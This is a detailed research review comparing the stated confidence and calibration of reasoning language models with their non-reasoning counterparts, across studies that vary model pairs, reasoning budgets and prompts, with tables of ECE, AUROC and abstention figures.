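The prompt asked each model to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and finally to choose one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely reasoned about their confidence, so the researchers removed the marker that ends the chain of thought, inserted a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process", and had these models continue from there. Their non-reasoning counterparts did not get this added sentence. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave the non-reasoning models a separate turn to assess their confidence,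 but they still scored worse than the reasoning models on both factual datasets.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
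| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these results. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1's accuracy was 7 points lower than GLM-4's, which on its own would raise an overconfident model's ECE, yet GLM-Z1's ECE was lower. The reasoning models seem to have used the confidence scale differently. Qwen2.5 placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence classes, while R1-Distill spread its answers more widely, and its stated confidence closely matched its accuracy wherever it was above 60%.

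Despite the improvement, the models are still poorly calibrated on harder facts. GLM-Z1's Brier score on NonambigQA was 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.245 it would have scored by stating 57%, its average accuracy, for every answer. Yoon and colleagues note that reasoning models rarely state less than 55% confidence, which harms calibration most on questions they often get wrong.

On the multiple-choice tests, the effects of accuracy and confidence on calibration are harder to separate. EXAONE-Deep had an ECE of 0.036 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, against 0.156 for EXAONE-3.5, but its accuracy was also much higher, at 81% against 60%. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by no more than its ECE, so EXAONE-3.5's average was at most 75% and EXAONE-Deep's was at least 77%. The reasoning model was therefore more confident, and its better calibration came from higher accuracy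 rather than lower confidence.

The GLM pair is a better test because both models got 40.2% right on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. ECE was 0.460 for GLM-4 and 0.327 for GLM-Z1, so the calibration gain came from a difference in confidence alone. GLM-Z1 was still badly overconfident.

### The count of 33 out of 36

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. They report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 settings, but two problems in their tables affect this count.

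In the May 2025 preprint, QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode have identical accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC to three decimal places on all six datasets, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. Leaving one out makes the count 27 out of 30. Yoon and colleagues still report 33 out of 36 in the abstract of the NeurIPS version.

The other problem is a further exception in ECE, which appears only in the full results because the main table for the multiple-choice tests is limited to Brier scores and AUROC. R1-Distill's ECE on MMLU-Pro mathematics was 0.105, against 0.094 for Qwen2.5. Counting this exception gives 32 out of 36, or 26 out of 30 without the duplicate.

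Neither correction changes the overall pattern. The duplicate matters more for the claim about Qwen3, the only pair in which one network produced both sets of answers, but the preprint has separate figures for Qwen3 from a version of the test that offered the ten phrases without their probabilities. In that version, thinking lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, while accuracy rose by less than 3 points on each.

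The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge all concern AUROC. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on both mathematical sets, and EXAONE-3.5 beat EXAONE-Deep on non-mathematical SuperGPQA. The researchers found that the non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the closest. They call the resulting advantage unearned. However, a missing answer is a good sign of a mistake, so the lower figure would help users decide which answers to check.

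Small AUROC differences may also be due to chance. Across five new samples of TriviaQA questions, AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is larger than R1-Distill's lead over Qwen2.5 in the table. When the researchers generated answers with random sampling at the settings recommended for R1-Distill, that lead disappeared on both factual datasets. R1-Distill still had lower ECE in both checks.

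### Stopping the reasoning early

If long reasoning improves confidence, the improvement should grow as the model reasons. To test this, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model give an answer and its confidence at each point. They used the two factual datasets because accuracy on them changes little when reasoning stops early.

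In one example, the question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill would have answered "Cleisthenes" at every point in its reasoning. Its confidence rose when it identified Cleisthenes as the council's creator, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again after it ruled Pericles out.

Over whole datasets, the reasoning models' Brier scores and AUROC improved steadily as the chain of thought progressed, and ECE did too for all but Qwen3. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no significant trend, and where they did, their scores got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best with no chain of thought.

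Giving R1-Distill its full reasoning chain instead of none lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.042 on TriviaQA and from 0.359 to 0.195 on NonambigQA. It also raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.782 on TriviaQA and from 0.618 to 0.749 on NonambigQA. Because the network stays the same, this is strong evidence that the content of the chain affects stated confidence. But R1-Distill was trained to answer after long reasoning, so the no-reasoning baseline is artificial, and there the model was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5 after an ordinary chain of thought. Part of the improvement may come from returning R1-Distill to the way it was trained to answer.

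When the researchers appended "Wait," at the natural end of the chain of thought and let the model continue reasoning, its calibration did not consistently improve. This result is relevant to experiments with reasoning budgets.

### Removing parts of the reasoning

Long chains of thought contain hedges, detours and sometimes an assessment of the model's own confidence. To find out which of these matter, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's chains and asked the model again for an answer and its confidence. They removed the confidence assessment by cutting the chain just before it. They used GPT-4.1 for the other edits, either to rewrite hedged statements as plain ones ("I think it's associated with Denmark" became "It is associated with Denmark") or to keep only the steps that supported the final answer.

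| R1-Distill's chain of thought | TriviaQA ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the confidence assessment had little effect, so thinking about the question seems to matter more than thinking about confidence. Removing the hedges made R1-Distill more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and its answers were usually right at 95% and wrong at 65%. The hedges apparently lower confidence in general, without singling out the answers that deserve lower confidence.

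Without alternatives and backtracking, ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. Yoon and colleagues conclude that these two behaviors contribute most to calibration. The ECE results support this, but the AUROC results give weaker support. GPT-4.1 edited only the part of the chain before the confidence assessment, so the second row of the table is probably a fairer baseline than the first. Compared with that row, removing alternatives and backtracking lowered AUROC from 0.763 to 0.734 on TriviaQA but raised it slightly on NonambigQA, from 0.718 to 0.728.

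Besides straightening the reasoning, the edit deleted whatever counted against the final answer. This left a shorter, one-sided argument, which gives a reader good reason to be more confident. The experiment shows that doubts in the text keep R1-Distill's confidence lower, but not whether the model needs to explore alternatives itself or would respond in the same way to a list of objections from elsewhere.

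### Showing ordinary models how to reason slowly

In their last follow-up, Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's chains of thought into the prompts of non-reasoning models as examples. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. GLM-4 improved most, with ECE falling from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Without further training, it matched GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA and did better on NonambigQA.

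This gain is overstated because the researchers compared the new results with those from the two-turn version of the prompt, on which the non-reasoning models generally did worse than on the original. With the original prompt, GLM-4's ECE was already 0.084 and 0.246 on the two datasets. Compared with the original-prompt results, all three models still improved in ECE on both datasets, but Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696.

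This test shows that ordinary models can produce better-calibrated confidence when the prompt leads them to write differently, so reasoning training isn't necessary for the improvement. The NeurIPS abstract by Yoon and colleagues describes the test as "fully isolating" slow thinking as the source of the gains, which is too strong because the reported comparison lacks a control with three examples of ordinary reasoning. Examples can change a model's tone and its use of the confidence scale as well as its method.

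### Learning by imitation and by reinforcement

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared reasoning models trained in different ways. R1-Distill's developers trained a Qwen2.5 base model to imitate a stronger model, using 800,000 examples from that model, 600,000 of them long chains of reasoning. DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B (the OR1-Preview of the previous study) are R1-Distill models trained further with reinforcement learning, DeepCoder on programming and Skywork on mathematics. The paper compared all these models with Qwen2.5-Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The models wrote up to 32,000 tokens and then gave their confidence as a percentage.

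The largest changes came on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The researchers ran each of 60 problems five times. The table shows the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is the highest average confidence consistent with the published figures. If a model was overconfident at every confidence level, which is plausible with errors this large, the sum equals its actual average confidence.

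| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11% | 0.760 | 87% | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-14B (imitation) | 47% | 0.342 | 81% | 0.847 |
| DeepCoder-14B (reinforcement) | 58% | 0.222 | 80% | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10% | 0.752 | 85% | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-32B (imitation) | 66% | 0.240 | 90% | 0.813 |
| Skywork-32B (reinforcement) | 51% | 0.183 | 70% | 0.928 |
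| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 0.570 | 80% | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement) | 68% | 0.136 | 82% | 0.942 |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 probably had about the same average confidence, close to 80%. R1's ECE was lower mainly because it solved three times as many problems. The same explanation fits most of the other differences, apart from Skywork, which seems to have been much less confident than the R1-Distill model it came from. The rise in AUROC is more informative, since higher accuracy alone does not improve the ranking of answers. However, Qwen2.5's AUROC is uncertain because the 32B model gave only about 29 correct answers in 300 attempts.

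Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration beyond what imitation achieves, even on subjects not covered in training. DeepCoder and Skywork are a good test of this because both started from R1-Distill models. On GPQA, Skywork's accuracy was only 1 point higher than R1-Distill's, while its ECE was 0.174 compared with 0.217. On SuperGPQA, accuracy rose by 2 points and ECE fell from 0.352 to 0.298. Higher accuracy alone can't explain improvements this large. It could explain DeepCoder's, since its ECE fell by about 0.02 on GPQA and 0.01 on SuperGPQA, no more than its accuracy rose. The evidence that reinforcement learning has a separate effect on calibration therefore comes largely from Skywork.

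The researchers also saw a possible drawback of imitation training, which often lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, a measure of how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. On AIME, this was 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.753 for R1-Distill-32B. But ranking answers at random would score about the model's share of wrong answers, which was 0.90 for Qwen2.5 and 0.34 for R1-Distill. R1-Distill beat that baseline by far more, so its lower score reflects fewer errors rather than a weaker ability to spot them.

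Across science questions, longer chains of thought were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. Harder questions probably produce both longer chains and more mistakes, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of making a model reason for longer.

### Factual questions and "I don't know"

On factual questions, Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Yoon and colleagues, although both compared R1-Distill-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. Zeng and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short questions that are very hard for language models, and FreshQA, which includes recent events and false premises. R1-Distill-32B had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-32B on both tests, at 0.702 against 0.623 on SimpleQA and 0.483 against 0.438 on FreshQA.

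The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions. The researchers calculated ECE only for questions that a model attempted, so a model that declined the hardest ones was scored on an easier set. To allow for this, they separately analyzed the questions that all models of the same size attempted and those that only the reasoning models attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions | Accuracy where only reasoning models answered |
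|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 | – |
| R1-Distill-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 | 2.4% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 | – |
| R1-Distill-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 | 3.7% |
| Skywork-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 11.4% |

On shared questions, R1-Distill-32B was as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B but more overconfident, so the choice of questions explains only part of the difference. Skywork's calibration was close to Qwen2.5's, and DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated than V3.

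The non-reasoning models were generally right to decline the questions they did. R1-Distill-32B answered about 2,400 questions that Qwen2.5-32B had declined, getting about 90 right and over 2,300 wrong, with an average confidence of about 75%. Almost any penalty for wrong answers would outweigh the gain from the additional correct ones.

Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI's researchers had found the opposite with their own models, where o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. Reasoning training therefore does not always make models say "I don't know" less often. AbstentionBench and later experiments measure this effect more directly.

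### Why the two studies disagree about facts

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the conflict. R1-Distill-32B answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA questions. A model that rarely states less than 55% confidence can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, but on SimpleQA its average confidence will be at least about 48 points above its accuracy. Making better use of the range between 60% and 95% helps little when nearly every answer is wrong.

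The comparison also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated their factual tests with a plain number in place of the ten classes, much as Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. The reasoning models' advantage in ECE largely disappeared on NonambigQA. R1-Distill had 0.380 against Qwen2.5's 0.374, and GLM-Z1 was clearly worse than GLM-4, at 0.306 against 0.217. AUROC still favored the reasoning model in all four pairs on both datasets, often by more than with the classes. The plain numbers were generally too high, though they ranked answers well.

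Zeng and colleagues also asked for confidence in a second turn, after the model had answered. On AIME, this cut Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 0.752 to 0.289, close to the 0.193 of R1-Distill-32B with the same prompt. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551 while V3's stayed at about 0.5, so R1 went from better calibrated than V3 to worse. The researchers say that large reasoning models are consistently better calibrated on facts, but this result is an exception. In both cases, changing the prompt shifted ECE by more than the gap between most paired models.

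### Related evidence from 2026

The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and the closest work from 2026, *Calibration Is Not Enough*, does not repeat either design on newer pairs. It compares the averages of instruction-tuned and reasoning models on three sets of short factual questions, including TriviaQA, and reports only minor differences. It attributes this to such questions needing little multi-step reasoning. The earlier study, by contrast, found large ECE gains on TriviaQA, though an average over groups of models can hide differences within a pair.

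Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined the reasoning of 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses for behaviors such as self-correction. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for non-reasoning models, and also expressed doubt much more often. Yet GPT-4o judged that certainty matched the strength of the reasoning about equally often in both groups. It found a match in 66% of reasoning models' responses and 68% of non-reasoning models' responses on MATH-500, and in 41% and 47%, respectively, on MMLU-Pro.

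These labels are weak evidence about calibration. The models did not state a probability, and GPT-4o saw the correct answer before judging. Among the text-only models, 99.6% of the responses GPT-4o labeled as calibrated were correct, compared with 20% of the rest, so the label may largely reflect whether the answer was right. The findings on particular behaviors are more useful. When Qwen3-4B's thinking version answered the same problem eight times, responses with self-correction were correct 27 percentage points more often on average than those without it, while responses that expressed doubt were correct about as often as those that didn't. The result for doubt fits the earlier editing experiment, in which removing hedges did not make R1-Distill worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

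Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks but did not test the models' non-reasoning counterparts. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among a moderate number of sampled answers did. It is therefore a useful signal in reasoning models, but the study does not show whether reasoning training improved it.

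### What matched pairs cannot isolate

R1-Distill and Qwen2.5-Instruct both come from a Qwen2.5 base model, but they differ in more than the length of their reasoning. R1-Distill learned from long chains of thought, while Qwen2.5-Instruct received general training to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. Either kind of training could change stated confidence.

The instruction-tuned model may also be a poor baseline. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, and attributes this to the later training. A reasoning model could therefore appear better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart because it missed some of the training that worsened the counterpart's calibration, even if reasoning contributed nothing.

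The same difficulty affects the counts of "I don't know". General instruction training may have taught Qwen2.5 to decline questions, and R1-Distill may never have had similar training. If so, R1-Distill answers readily because it was never trained to abstain, rather than because reasoning removed an ability to do so. DeepCoder and Skywork declined about as few questions as the R1-Distill models they started from, so in these two cases reinforcement learning did little to reduce abstention further.

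Comparing one network with reasoning on and off keeps the weights the same, but the results can still depend on how its developers trained the two modes. The effect of reasoning varied between models in *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests them on questions about videos, some of them unanswerable. Thinking raised the abstention recall of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4 to 13 percentage points, whereas the thinking version of Qwen3-VL abstained less than its instruction-tuned counterpart under the standard prompt.

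## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

Researchers can avoid the training differences in matched pairs by varying the reasoning budget of a single model. Yoon and colleagues did something similar when they cut R1-Distill's reasoning short, and its confidence improved as they kept more of the chain of thought. In several other experiments, longer reasoning produced overconfidence. These experiments differ in how the budget was set, the kind of confidence measured, and what counted as a correct answer.

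### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) also tested R1-Distill, using 270 questions. Just under half were mathematics problems from GSM8K and AIME, and the rest came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU, with MMLU's multiple-choice options removed. The researchers set a budget for the length of the reasoning. They cut off the chain of thought if it reached the budget, and if it ended sooner, they appended "Wait," and had the model continue. The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer matched the reference.

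Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing which answers were correct. With a reasoning budget of a few hundred tokens, AUROC rose to 0.80, making stated confidence a useful signal, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model was still badly overconfident when wrong.

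Podolak and Verma compared this signal with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The method samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Podolak and Verma sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning, had GPT-4o-mini group them by meaning, and took the largest group as the model's answer. Low entropy across the groups counts as high confidence. For example, if six answers to "The Fitzwilliam Museum is in which British town or city?" mean Cambridge, three mean Oxford and one means London, the entropy is about 0.90, using natural logarithms. If all ten mean Cambridge, the entropy is zero, even if some say "Cambridge" and others "the city of Cambridge".

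Measuring semantic entropy from ten short answers takes about 220 tokens per question, compared with 15 for one answer and its stated confidence. Podolak and Verma suspected that semantic entropy did better because of this extra computation, so they also tested stated confidence with a budget of about 220 tokens.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Factual AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics AUROC |
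|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The result on factual questions is more informative because accuracy hardly changed. Reasoning greatly helped the model judge whether its answer was right, though it did little to help it find the answer. In mathematics, the two methods were applied to different sets of answers, of which 56% and 25% were correct, so their AUROCs are not directly comparable. Stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close to semantic entropy in mathematics.

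Podolak and Verma report that a model's confidence on factual questions kept improving as they used the "Wait," technique to force it to reason for longer. Yoon and colleagues used the same technique on the same model and found no consistent gain beyond the point where it would have stopped reasoning on its own. Podolak and Verma tested fewer than 150 factual questions, which is too few to overturn that result.

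### A second model reads the reasoning

Podolak and Verma argue that R1-Distill has to write out alternative answers before it states its confidence, and that the stated confidence summarizes what it wrote. They think the model has no internal estimate of its uncertainty that it can report directly. If they are right, another model should be able to recover the same confidence from the text.

To test this, the researchers gave R1-Distill's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and then predicted which one R1-Distill would choose. They used the entropy of this prediction as a measure of uncertainty. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost equal to the 0.851 of R1-Distill's own stated confidence.

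The reader's confidence scores and R1-Distill's separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but they often differed on particular answers, with a rank correlation of only 0.57.

The reader may also have had an unfair advantage. GPT-4o-mini listed the candidate answers and was instructed to add the correct one if the reasoning hadn't mentioned it. So the list always contained at least one rival to R1-Distill's answer when that answer was wrong, but might contain none when it was right. More candidates can mean higher entropy, which would help the reader's score identify wrong answers. This can't explain the whole result, because the reader also improved as it saw more of the reasoning.

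Even a perfect match would not show that the model lacks an internal estimate. Its stated confidence without reasoning may be poor only because it does not reflect information in the model's activations. Kale's probes detected such unreported information in other models before they answered. Requiring an immediate answer is also a poor way to test a model trained to reason at length first.

### Low, medium and high effort

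Users of commercial models usually choose an effort setting or a maximum budget, and the model decides when to stop. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of effort in OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used o3-mini's built-in low, medium and high settings, and gave Claude token budgets they estimated to be equivalent. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, and the researchers checked the answers against the benchmarks' answer keys.

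On GPQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%, averaged over the two models. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8 points if confidence had stayed the same. In that case, calibration improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

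On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly with more effort, while ECE rose much more. On StrategyQA, where the models were already fairly accurate, neither changed much. The contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA is plausible because more reasoning can correct a calculation but cannot supply a date the model never learned.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero in every confidence bin, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini but only 2 for Claude. The extra reasoning made both models more confident in answers that were still wrong.

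These results don't show that either model became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If o3-mini's confidence also rose by 7 points on the questions it got right, its answers would keep the same ranking by confidence, and a user could correct the figures by subtracting 7 points. AUROC would show whether the ranking got worse, but Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error. In the version published in 2026, they suggest that longer reasoning concentrates the model's token probabilities on its most likely line of thought. They couldn't test this explanation because they had no access to these models' token probabilities.

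*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was worst calibrated after brief reasoning. However, the study used only 47 trick questions and tested only this model at several reasoning budgets. Its figures are also inconsistent. It reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 without reasoning, but average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.493, and ECE cannot be smaller than that difference.

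### Reviewing the finished reasoning

A model can also spend extra computation checking its reasoning after it answers. Mei and colleagues gave the question, the reasoning and the answer to a fresh session of the same model and asked for a new confidence figure, without letting it change the answer. A neutral prompt asked the model to think about the reasoning, a more critical one asked it to identify flaws, and a third asked for flaws but hid the original confidence figure.

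In one example, a model gave 1961 as the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra, with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. In the critical review, the model wrote that its reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses, and lowered its confidence to 20%.

The neutral prompt slightly raised the average ECE of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while both critical prompts lowered it, most on SimpleQA. The improvement came from o3-mini and R1. Claude's calibration worsened, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

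As with Kaddour and colleagues' bug-hunting prompt, the critical prompts may simply have lowered o3-mini's and R1's confidence on all questions. The prompt that hid the original confidence improved average ECE on SimpleQA but slightly worsened it on the easier StrategyQA, which fits this explanation.

It is less clear why Claude's confidence rose. Claude was initially the best calibrated of the models, so it had less to gain from a review, but that doesn't explain why the review made it more confident. The reviewing session also may not have seen the reasoning that produced the answer. When a model's chain of thought was hidden, the researchers asked the model to include its reasoning in its response, and this stated reasoning can differ from the original.

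### Estimating how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge experts' confidence in statements about climate change. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many of their statements with the experts' confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and how far scientists agree. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked the model to choose "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" for each. They varied its thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens and counted an answer as correct if it matched the experts' label.

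To measure overconfidence, they converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. Gemini was 6% overconfident without thinking and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. They found a similar rise, from 15.6% to 35.6%, when Gemini estimated how confidently the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified substances and exposures as causes of cancer.

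In this experiment, Gemini predicts the confidence label that experts gave each statement, so "high confidence" is its answer, not its confidence in that answer. Suppose Gemini labels many statements "high" and gives each label a 45% chance of matching the experts' choice. If 45% of the labels match, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, even if most of its mistakes are labels that are too high. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask Gemini for that probability, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning makes it a worse judge of its own answers.

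The experiment shows that a modest thinking budget can make a model overstate how well established a scientific claim is, but the effect of longer reasoning was less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. Gemini matched 125 of the 300 climate labels without thinking, 135 with a budget of 192 tokens (its best result), 107 with 768 tokens, and 125 with the maximum budget. The rise to 21.3% covers only the first 384 tokens, 1/64 of the range tested. A budget is an upper limit, so Gemini may not have used most of the largest ones.

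With web search, Gemini's accuracy rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence limits models more than their ability to reason does. However, the IPCC's reports are online, and each label appears directly after its statement, so Gemini may have found the labels instead of working them out from evidence.

### How an answer becomes predictable

For token probabilities, there is a simple reason to expect overconfidence after reasoning. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the chain of thought and $\hat{y}$ an answer. The probability that the model eventually writes this answer is an average over all the chains it might produce:

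$$P(\hat{y} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(\hat{y} \mid x, z).$$

Suppose a model reasons about which city was Australia's seat of government before Canberra, and seven out of ten chains conclude Melbourne while three conclude Sydney. Once a chain has named a city, the model might give that city a probability of 0.99 as its answer. A researcher who samples one chain and measures the probability of its answer would then find 0.99 whether the city is right or wrong.

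The uncertainty remains in the distribution over chains, $P(z \mid x)$. Averaged over the ten chains, the probability of "Melbourne" is about 0.70. After a single chain, the probability of the final token mostly measures whether the answer follows from the text before it. An immediate answer has no written conclusion to follow, so its probability can reflect more of the model's uncertainty.

Fu and colleagues observed this inflation in confidence in all seven of their models and in nearly all 57 subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for five of the models, most sharply for two Llama models. For one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, it went from 0.11 to 0.28. ECE fell for the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because their gains in accuracy hid the inflation.

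The probability assigned to wrong answers rose more than the probability assigned to right ones, which Fu and colleagues emphasize in their title. Part of this difference is probably a ceiling effect, because right answers started with higher probabilities and a probability of 0.95 has little room to rise. The results by subject are stronger evidence of a problem. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning had little effect on accuracy and often lowered it, yet the probability assigned to wrong answers rose considerably.

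*The Cost of Reasoning* tests the explanation directly in models that answer questions about images. It calls the effect "implicit answer conditioning", because the reasoning already contains or implies the answer. In one test, the researchers measured the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B assigned to its final answer at successive points in its reasoning about math questions. The probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

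In the same study, final answers were also more probable when the reasoning mentioned them more often, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning was associated with lower probabilities, so length doesn't explain the inflation, but the content of the reasoning might.

To test that, the researchers masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and measured the answer's probability again. They used 3,900 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the answer, from OK-VQA, a set of questions that require both an image and general knowledge. They scored the probabilities by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the probabilities rank answers perfectly and 0 if they rank them no better than chance.

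| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random words masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer restored almost all of the lost ranking quality, while masking the same number of random tokens restored little. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the answers stayed the same and only the text before them changed. Masking helped much less on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images. A calculation such as "12 divided by 4" can determine an answer without stating it, and deleting numbers can also damage the reasoning.

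Some of the inflation in confidence may have another cause. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a model had to choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It described all four as symptoms, then chose the correct option. That option's probability was about 10 points higher than when the model answered immediately, even though its reasoning counted against that option.

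### When the model judges its own answer

*The Cost of Reasoning* also measures what it calls self-reported confidence. After the model answered, the researchers asked it whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability of "yes" relative to "no". This measure is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) than to a written percentage. When testing the effect of reasoning, the researchers also had the model explain why it was or wasn't confident before it said yes or no.

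A third method sampled ten answers and measured how many agreed with the most common one. The table gives each method's prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B, without and with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Test | Accuracy | Answer's token probability | Self-reported confidence | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
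| OK-VQA | 56% → 52% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38% → 46% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| MathVista | 64% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

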